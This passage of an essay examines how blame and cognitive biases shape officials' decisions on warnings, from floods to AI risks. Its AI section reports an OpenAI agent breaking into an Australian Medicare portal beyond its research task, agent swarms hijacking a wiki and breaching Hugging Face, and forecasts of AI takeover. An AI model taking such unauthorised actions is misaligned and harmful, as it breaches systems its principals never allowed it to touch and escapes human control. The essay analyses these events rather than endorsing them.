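| Omission bias doubles blame for false alarms | 2 | 19 | 9.5% |
| Hindsight and outcome bias double blame for missed warnings | 1 | 38 | 2.6% |
| Both kinds of blame double | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Suppose the chance of a flood is 8%, which is high enough to justify evacuating. If omission bias has doubled F, the expected blame is 1.84 for evacuating and 1.52 for waiting, so an official who wants to avoid blame will wait. Now suppose the chance is 3%, which is too low to justify evacuating. If hindsight and outcome bias have doubled M, the expected blame is 1.14 for waiting and 0.97 for evacuating, so the same official will evacuate.

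When both kinds of blame double, the threshold returns to 5%, because it depends only on the ratio of F to M. The biases offset each other here only because they are equally strong in this example, and they may not be in practice.

The formula changes if a prevented disaster looks like a false alarm, as when a regulator shuts a plant that would have exploded. Escalating then brings blame F whether or not the danger was real, and the threshold becomes F/M. With F = 1 and M = 19, it rises only from 5% to 5.3%. The change is much larger when people blame the two errors more equally. If a false alarm draws half as much blame as a missed warning, the threshold rises from 33% to 50%. If they draw the same blame, it rises from 50% to 100%, and escalating never reduces the official's expected blame.

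*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) reaches a similar result with a model of a policymaker who wants to stay in office. The public sees outcomes but not what the policymaker did, and uses those outcomes to judge the policymaker's ability. If a catastrophe is rare enough, the policymaker neglects to guard against it and works on things that benefit the public in ordinary times. The model fits preparation the public rarely notices, such as maintaining a levee, better than it fits an evacuation, which everyone notices.

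### What the calculation assumes

The doublings are only illustrations, because experiments measure the biases in rating points or standard deviations, which don't convert into multiples of blame. A bias can also affect both kinds of error. Hindsight bias can make the danger look smaller after a false alarm, which raises F, and outcome bias lowers the rating of any decision that ended badly. Doubling M alone assumes that these two biases are stronger after a disaster. Doubling F for omission bias makes most sense when the evacuation itself has hurt someone, and a clear duty to act might reduce that bias.

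The calculation also assumes that M doesn't depend on what the official knew. But an official who ignored a written estimate of 30% should expect more blame than one who ignored an estimate of 3%. In Kneer and Skoczen's farm experiment, an expert's testimony that the risk had been 5% roughly halved the effect of the outcome on blame.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the official cares only about blame. Suppose instead that the official gives equal weight to blame and to the public's avoidable losses, measured on the same scale. Doubling F then raises the threshold only to 3/41, or 7.3%, and the official still evacuates at 8%. Doubling M lowers it to 2/59, or 3.4%, and the official still waits at 3%. In these examples, the biases change the decision only if the official gives more weight to blame than to the public's losses.

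Some of the harm officials fear from a false alarm also falls on the public. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) describes a simulation of flood warnings in which people's trust changes after each error. If false alarms damage trust more than missed floods do, forecasters should set a higher threshold for warning. An official who hesitates to evacuate in order to preserve that trust isn't putting a career ahead of residents' safety. But C, the cost of evacuating, already includes the loss of trust, so adding it as blame would count it twice.

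### Accountability and a risky drug

Calculating how officials would act if they responded to expected blame is easier than showing that they do. Choices can match blame without being caused by fear of it. The decision analysts studied by McGraw and colleagues, for example, had no blame to fear but still gave priority to the attacks for which people would blame the government most. Experiments that change how accountable people feel provide better evidence.

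Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug with benefits but risky side effects was acceptable for the American market. Participants were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable for their decision. When a new drug carried moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to put off the decision or try to pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

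Like ordering an evacuation, approving a drug can harm some people while protecting many more. Accountability seems to have had the same effect as a higher F. It also led participants to think about the problem in more complex ways, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their reluctance to approve the drug. Tetlock and Boettger attribute it to loss aversion and fear of blame, which reinforce each other when a change would hurt a recognisable group. They are cautious about calling the result irrational, because a choice that looks unreasonable by one ethical or political standard can look sensible by another.

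Accountability need not favour inaction. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said accountability nearly always influences decisions but doesn't always improve them. It sometimes leads people to defend what they already believe and sometimes to adopt the views of whoever will judge them. An official who expects an angry public inquiry after a flood may therefore respond differently from one who expects a complaint about wasted money.

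### Politicians share the public's biases

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. In one task, participants chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report that 67% of the 377 politicians chose whichever plan the researchers had presented as the status quo. The figure for citizens was 64%, too close to show a difference.

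The gap between politicians and citizens was larger in a task about a government loan programme that had returned less than planned. When officials asked for another $100 million and promised that it would recover the shortfall, 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to continue. Wording also affected politicians' choices. When choosing between a certain and a risky response to a disease, 41% took the risk if the researchers described the results as gains, and 80% if they described them as losses.

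These results make it harder to tell why an official is cautious. Someone who hesitates to order an evacuation may fear blame, or may share the public's preference for leaving things as they are.

Sheffer and colleagues also tested the effect of accountability. In the loan task, some politicians read that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. Of these politicians, 81% supported continuing the programme, compared with 86% of the others. In the task with two economic plans, 65% of politicians chose the status quo under high accountability and 70% under low accountability. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second was in the opposite direction to Tetlock and Boettger's result.

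The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Tetlock and Boettger's effect concerned changes that create victims, and neither economic plan would have killed anyone. Politicians also face elections and reporters all the time, so reading a sentence about either may add little to the pressure they already feel. With 377 participants, the estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a 14-point fall in support for the status quo to a 5-point rise. The study makes a large, general effect of accountability on politicians unlikely, but it can't rule out a strong effect when someone might die.

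### Defensive decisions in public offices

Some officials admit to making decisions partly to protect themselves. For *C. Y. A* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions. A manager decides defensively by rejecting the option that is best for the organisation and picking one that offers more personal protection. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year had been partly defensive. Four in five reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that at least half of the ten were partly defensive.

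One manager expected that keeping a senior colleague on the team would seriously harm the service, but kept the colleague to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Avoiding conflict was the main theme in 35% of the examples managers gave, and giving in to superiors was the main theme in 19%. Managers who worked under the direct influence of local politicians did not report more defensive decisions than others. Officials may therefore be trying to avoid blame from people they work with more often than from voters or the press.

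Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams dealt better with failure, with a correlation of −0.31. This fits the idea that blame makes people defensive, but managers who decide defensively may also see their teams more negatively. Artinger and colleagues think the survey understates the problem, partly because department heads who feared bad results may not have passed on the invitation. But frustrated managers may have been keener to answer, which would make the survey overstate the problem.

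A defensive decision isn't always cautious. Artinger and colleagues describe investors before the 2008 financial crisis who thought an asset was overpriced but bought it because everyone else was buying. They also cite a survey in which 93% of American doctors reported practising defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans. A missed tumour usually brings a doctor far more blame than a needless scan, so M is high compared with F and doctors protect themselves by doing more. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, likewise say that officials who fear personal losses either do nothing or choose something other than what the public interest requires.

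The newer *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence of cause, from a scenario experiment with 315 managers in a large organisation. Managers made more defensive decisions when people felt unsafe admitting mistakes and the leader also lacked authenticity (roughly, openness and humility). Either a safe team or an authentic leader was enough to prevent the increase. The paper gives a first estimate that the opportunities lost to defensive decisions were worth 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue.

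A desire to serve the public may do little to prevent defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) reports a survey of 144 German public financial managers that found no significant direct link between the two, though a survey of this size could easily miss a modest one.

All this research shows that officials often protect themselves, but it concerns staffing, budgets and other routine business. An emergency might make them more defensive because they could face greater blame, or less defensive because lives are at stake.

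### When the last mistake sets the next threshold

F and M can also change over time. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe a cycle in which critics attack an agency for missing a threat, so it lowers its threshold and raises more false alarms. When it gets a reputation for false alarms, it raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss the next threat. Their main examples are the September 11 attacks, after which critics accused American agencies of failing to piece together the evidence they had, and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, after which critics accused them of reading too much into the evidence.

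Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, but it doesn't make an agency better at telling real threats from harmless ones. In the town by the river, doubled blame after a flood would lower the official's threshold to 2.6%, and doubled blame after the resulting false alarms would bring it back to 5%. Tetlock and Mellers describe this cycle as plausible but don't measure how often it happens. Two famous failures can't show that agencies' thresholds moved this way.

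### Hedging between escalating and waiting

Officials have more options than the calculation includes. They can delay, make the warning vague, exaggerate the danger or hand the decision to someone else. These options become more attractive as total blame rises, even if the ratio of F to M stays the same.

Suppose an official can hedge and receive 1.2 units of blame whatever happens. With F = 1 and M = 19, the expected blame for evacuating is never above 1, so hedging is never worthwhile. If both kinds of blame double, the threshold for evacuating is still 5%, but hedging now brings less expected blame than either evacuating or waiting when the chance of a flood is between about 3% and 40%. Biases that cancel out in the choice between evacuating and waiting can therefore still lead officials to hedge instead.

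Officials who wait for more data benefit from omission bias, because if a flood arrives during the delay, they seem not to have decided anything yet. Waiting is sensible when new information could change the decision and would arrive in time. If the chance of a flood is 8%, it may be worth waiting an hour for a gauge reading that could lower the estimate to 2%. But if the most reassuring reading would lower it only to 6%, which still justifies evacuating, the hour is wasted. Observers may not notice the difference. Students in Baron and Hershey's study approved of a physician who ordered an X-ray that could not affect the treatment. Hindsight bias makes delay riskier for officials, because after a flood the evidence they already had will look sufficient to justify evacuating.

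Hindsight bias leads people to read the outcome back into a vague warning, so "flooding is possible" sounds like an ignored warning after a flood and suitably relaxed after a dry week. Tetlock and Mellers argue that intelligence agencies protect themselves by writing estimates that are informative but hard to prove wrong. They point out that a reader can't tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. This vagueness protects the forecaster but makes it harder for the official who must act on the forecast to defend the decision. An official who received a written estimate of 3% can show why waiting was reasonable, while one who was told only that a flood was "possible" will have to argue about what the word meant.

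**Stressing the worst case** exploits outcome bias, since people judge the warning by how things turned out and are relieved when the damage is smaller than they feared. In a 2011 NPR report about Hurricane Irene, the psychologist Peter McGraw said that exaggeration outrages people less than being told it is safe to stay and then losing their homes. This is his judgment, and the report gives no measurements to support it. Exaggeration also reduces trust, which officials may need when they issue a later warning. McGraw and his co-authors suggest giving government risk analysts fixed terms, so that they would not lose their jobs over an unlikely disaster and would have less reason to inflate risks. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey who helped lead the September 11 Commission, said in the NPR report that he had avoided much of the problem by explaining his reasoning openly.

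**Passing the decision on** relies on the leniency that omission bias gives to people who cause harm indirectly. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), a paper on the role of scientific advisers in the Covid-19 pandemic, traces the idea to the political scientist Kent Weaver. He observed in 1986 that politicians often give up control of a decision to avoid blame, because voters react more strongly to bad results than to good ones. National governments can shift blame to local authorities, citizens or experts. But experts can publicly blame the politicians, and if other experts disagree with them, the two sides may share the blame. Passing a decision down may not help either. In the experiment by Willemsen and colleagues, the manager got no less blame for leaving the decision to a technician.

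Precise forecasts make hedging harder, and a suitable scoring system can reward forecasters for making them. For a flood with a warning threshold of 20%, Taggart and Wilke give a forecaster 0.2 penalty points for a false alarm and 0.8 for a missed flood. With the evacuation threshold of 5%, the penalties would be 0.05 and 0.95, which restores the ratio of 1 to 19. Forecasters then get the best average score by reporting honestly whether the probability is above the threshold. Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence agencies to score their forecasts too, but they expect politicians to resist setting the penalties. Politicians who set them would be stating publicly how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one attack, and few want to admit they would tolerate any risk of missing one.

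## Warnings about AI: which way the biases push

Rivers flood often enough for forecasters to check how accurate their warnings are. Officials who receive warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) have far fewer past events to check them against. Some of these warnings concern misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into computer systems. Others concern AI systems that act against their developers' wishes or, in the worst case, take control away from people. Escalating could mean restricting who may use a model (a trained AI system), delaying its release, or ordering a company to stop developing it.

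None of the experiments on blame described so far asked people to judge an official's decision about AI. Predictions about which way the biases will push such decisions therefore have to rely on evidence about vaccines, football and terrorist attacks, which can support either direction.

### The case that the biases favour waiting

Suppose a regulator hears that a company's next model may be dangerous. Ordering the company to stop is a visible act, while letting it continue is an omission. If people blame harmful acts more than equally harmful omissions, the regulator risks more blame for a needless halt than for failing to prevent a disaster that does the same amount of damage.

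Experiments support the general asymmetry well, but applying it to regulators is an analogy, and the direction of the bias depends on whether companies can release models without approval. If they can, releasing a model is an act for the company, and stopping the release is an act for the regulator. The bias should therefore make companies more hesitant to release a dangerous model and regulators more hesitant to stop one. A licensing rule would reverse the effect on regulators by making approval the act. According to Newsday, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a framework for federal vetting, amid concern about powerful models' hacking abilities. If vetting ever becomes a condition of release, approving a dangerous model will be an act that critics can trace to officials on a specific date.

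A halt would also hurt particular companies, employees and customers, who could say exactly what they had lost, whereas nobody can name the people a future disaster would harm. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, accountable participants were especially reluctant to approve a drug that would hurt some people while saving more, which supports the premise that such harm would deter officials from ordering a halt. But the drug killed people, whereas a halted company mostly loses money, and the public may have little sympathy for a firm that lost sales because its product looked dangerous. Harm to users is more serious. Halting a model that would have helped doctors find tumours could lead to deaths, though those patients would be as hard to identify as the victims of the disaster.

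Officials who halt a project may never be able to show that they prevented anything. This premise rests on Li and Zhou's mathematical model and on simple arithmetic, and nobody has tested it with decisions about AI. It may be weaker for AI than for a chemical plant. After a plant closes, there is little evidence of whether it would have exploded, but researchers can keep testing an AI model that a company has withheld, and a rival may release a similar one. Tests can show what the model can do, but not what people would have done with it.

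Finally, the public has little precedent for judging who should halt an AI project, or on what evidence. In the football experiments, people held a coach more responsible for changing nothing only when an earlier defeat had given him a reason to change. By analogy, a regulator who waits may attract little blame as long as nobody expects them to act.

A lack of precedent may make waiting feel safe to a regulator before a disaster but leave the regulator open to blame afterwards. Without established rules, a regulator can't answer critics by pointing to normal practice, and critics can decide after the disaster what the regulator's duty had been.

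### The case that they favour escalating

People seem to blame governments based more on how terrible a disaster was than on how likely it was. McGraw and colleagues found this in experiments about terrorism. These experiments are closer to the case of AI warnings than the tennis story is, because participants judged a government that had failed to protect the public. An official who expects such blame has a reason to act even on an improbable warning.

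However, blame may not keep rising with the size of the loss. In the same research, attacks that killed 300 people drew no more blame than attacks that killed 50. Suppose a halt does 1 unit of harm and would avert a disaster that does 10,000. Halting is worthwhile whenever the disaster is more than 0.01% likely. But if the official expects at most 99 times as much blame for the disaster as for a needless halt, halting reduces expected blame only when the probability is above 1%. An AI takeover might even eliminate the voters, courts and inquiries that assign blame, in which case an official who cared only about blame would have no reason to guard against it. Fear of blame should therefore influence decisions most when the possible disaster is of middling size, such as an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals.

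Public warnings also leave a record. After a disaster, journalists could find them within minutes, and Fischhoff's experiments show that facts pointing to an outcome seem more relevant once people know it happened. These experiments are good evidence about judgments after the event, but none tested whether officials anticipate hindsight and act sooner because of it. The record also includes reassurances, which an official who waited could cite. If years pass without a disaster, hindsight will make the warnings look foolish and any halt look wasteful.

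Olsen's Danish experiments support the further premise that people expect officials to respond, but they were about policymakers who already faced a problem. A warning about AI is a forecast until something goes wrong. Officials can also respond without escalating, by setting up a taskforce or announcing a review. The public's preference for action may therefore lead to a lot of visible activity that doesn't reduce the danger.

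The two cases are compatible because they apply at different times. The conditions that favour waiting are strongest when the danger is only a forecast and no single official is responsible for it. An incident that everyone can see weakens most of these conditions. Three episodes from 2026 give some idea of how this works in practice, though they are too few to establish a rule.

### Anthropic holds back a model

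On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to a small group of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, through an initiative called Project Glasswing. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company warned that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences.

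People immediately disagreed about whether this was caution or publicity. The think tank IAPS, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responded to a complaint that he had been too alarmist by saying he was "50/50" on the question.

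Better evidence soon arrived. The British government's AI Security Institute found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests of hacking ability, most of which measured how well a model could exploit a known software flaw. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the recent trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

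The evidence about finding new flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

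Some sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed the apparent match partly to results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests that were too easy to separate the two models. Even if the models had been equal, one release without a catastrophe would have been only weak evidence that the risk was low.

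Epoch AI used a fairer method, asking whether the model could do what Anthropic had said it could rather than whether a wave of attacks had followed. A successful precaution would have prevented such attacks, so their absence doesn't show that it was unnecessary. However, some of the most informative tests came out only after April, so they can't show what Anthropic should have concluded when it made its decision.

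The restriction fits the prediction that omission bias makes companies hesitate to release a dangerous model, but it fits other explanations equally well. Anthropic may have judged the risk correctly, or it may have gained from the impression that its product was too powerful to sell. The episode is also weak evidence about regulators, because omission bias pushes them toward allowing a release rather than blocking it. It is weak evidence about blame for false alarms too, because although critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, the company had not forced anyone to leave home or close a business.

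### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) hacked into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had asked the agent to research medical spending, and the agent had already failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

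OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past test and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. The agent had accessed non-public files but, as far as investigators knew, no personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, described the files as "not particularly sensitive" but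 the situation as "fundamentally unacceptable".

The blame was out of proportion to the damage, so it can't have depended only on severity. Marles's reason was that nobody had told the agent to break in, and he called the incident a warning about technology developed without safeguards. It was fair for him to use the result as evidence about a risk that officials still knew little about.

Albanese's complaint concerned an omission, and people usually judge omissions somewhat leniently. OpenAI had also been criticized for staying silent about another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reported that the company confirmed the hijacking only after Reuters broke the story. In both cases, however, OpenAI's own system had caused the harm. Omission bias disappeared in Baron's story about someone who failed to prevent a crime after helping to plan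 it, and a company that conceals its own agent's break-in is in a similar position. We can learn less from these episodes about how people judge an official who stays silent about a danger that somebody else created.

OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, so critics can blame it for the next 29 days of delay without relying on hindsight. To blame it for the first 54 days, they have to show that it should have found the breach sooner, among billions of other runs. That may be so, especially if the company had no system for spotting such behaviour, but the run is much easier to pick out now that everyone knows which one it was.

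Hindsight could distort judgments of the Australian government too. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the risks of AI agents after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent had entered the Medicare portal five weeks before the notice, which therefore came too late to prevent the intrusion, though it could have prompted officials to search their records for one. A critic might still present the notice as a warning that the government ignored before its own site was hacked.

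Information Age reports that the breach led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The messages also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. This fits the idea that officials become keener to act once a danger is visible. But the government might have proposed a law anyway, and wanting to control an announcement is a much smaller matter than wanting to avoid blame for a disaster.

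### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first, and they did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

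The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the US National Security Agency had already acted on 2 December, urging the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but it too saw no immediate threat.

Hardly any of the premises in favour of waiting applied here. Replacing cryptography takes money and work, but it has no obvious victims. These agencies have a clear duty to protect networks, and the replacement standards already existed. Experts can check a mathematical weakness whether or not anyone ever exploits it, so officials could show that the danger was real even if the switch prevented every attack. Officials moved quickly, as the account of blame would predict. The cost-loss model would predict the same without any biases, because a faster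 switch is a small expense compared with the very large loss it guards against.

The agencies' calls concerned the cryptography, not the AI research that had exposed its weaknesses. Halting that research would have had all the features that discourage officials from acting. But it also would not have fixed the weaknesses the companies had already found, so the agencies' choice does not prove bias.

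Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Financial Times reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance. If no attack ever comes, some people may call the rush a false alarm, although faster replacement may have prevented an attack.

### Advice from AI models

Officials may ask AI models for advice about a warning, and the models can be biased too. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how 285 Americans and several large language models, the systems behind chatbots, responded to 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A second study found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

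The biases may come from the way companies turn a model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version with extra training as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without that training and a third trained on data from psychology experiments did not. The comparison covered only one family of models, so it can't establish the cause in others, and the research did not test whether biased advice changes what people do.

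Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested more models with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless the driver objects. A model that would say nothing as the driver in either version lets the default decide whether the deer lives, which Lee and colleagues count as omission bias. A model that would speak up in both shows the opposite, an action bias.

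| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 85% |

Larger models showed less omission bias than smaller ones from the same family. The rate fell from 49% in the small version of Llama 3.1 to 11% in the large one. These figures overstate how often the bias would appear in ordinary use, because the researchers picked scenarios on which moral philosophies conflict. The eight models in the main test averaged 30% on those scenarios and about 17% on a random sample.

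A more serious weakness of the test is that inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that favours the word "no" would seem to have omission bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the two biases by varying the wording, the order of the answers and their labels across 20 dilemmas and ten models. With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 70 percentage points less likely to endorse a course of action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Some of its apparent omission bias may therefore be a bias towards the word "no". A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tended to agree with whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were labelled A and B.

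An official who asks "Should we halt this project?" may therefore get different advice from one who asks "Should we let it continue?", and which way the error goes depends on the model. Asking both questions would at least expose the inconsistency. Other remedies have drawbacks. When Lee and colleagues told models to reason step by step, average omission bias fell from 30% to 14%, but action bias rose from 6% to 14%. Telling models to argue against their first answer, which is similar to exercises that reduce hindsight bias in people, raised omission bias to 40%.

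An adviser with true omission bias would push a company towards withholding a model and a regulator towards leaving the company alone. None of this research tested scenarios involving warnings about AI, and stronger models than the ones it studied were available by December 2026.

### Conflicting signals in December 2026

Officials deciding what to do about AI at the end of 2026 had differing forecasts from well-informed people. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in November that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In June, the Forecasting Research Institute had published much later dates for a different milestone, AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050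 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047.

Google DeepMind's statements about its own work were mixed. In October, according to Decrypt, the company reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

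Each statement could look very different once people know what happened.

| Statement from 2026 | After an AI disaster | After many quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's three-year warning | A clear signal that officials ignored | Alarmism |
| Forecasts of 2047 and 2050 | False comfort | Sound judgment |
| Google DeepMind's October report | A misleading reassurance | An accurate measurement |
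| Kavukcuoglu's November remark | An admission of the danger | Promotion |

The statements conflict less than they seem to. A median date of 2050 is compatible with a substantial chance of an earlier one, and AI might become dangerous before it outperforms professionals in every occupation. The forecasters also answered in April and May, before the summer's breaches became public. Google DeepMind's October report concerned its overall rate of progress, while Kavukcuoglu may have meant particular improvements.

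Christiano's phrase "high risk" could mean 20% or 80%, but either figure would be far above the threshold for an inexpensive precaution, such as outside testing before release. Halting development is harder to assess, because L counts only the loss that the halt would avert. If one country stopped its companies and others carried on, the halt might avert little of the danger even if Christiano were right. If an official waited because a halt seemed unlikely to work, people could easily conclude after a disaster, wrongly, that the official hadn't taken the warning seriously.
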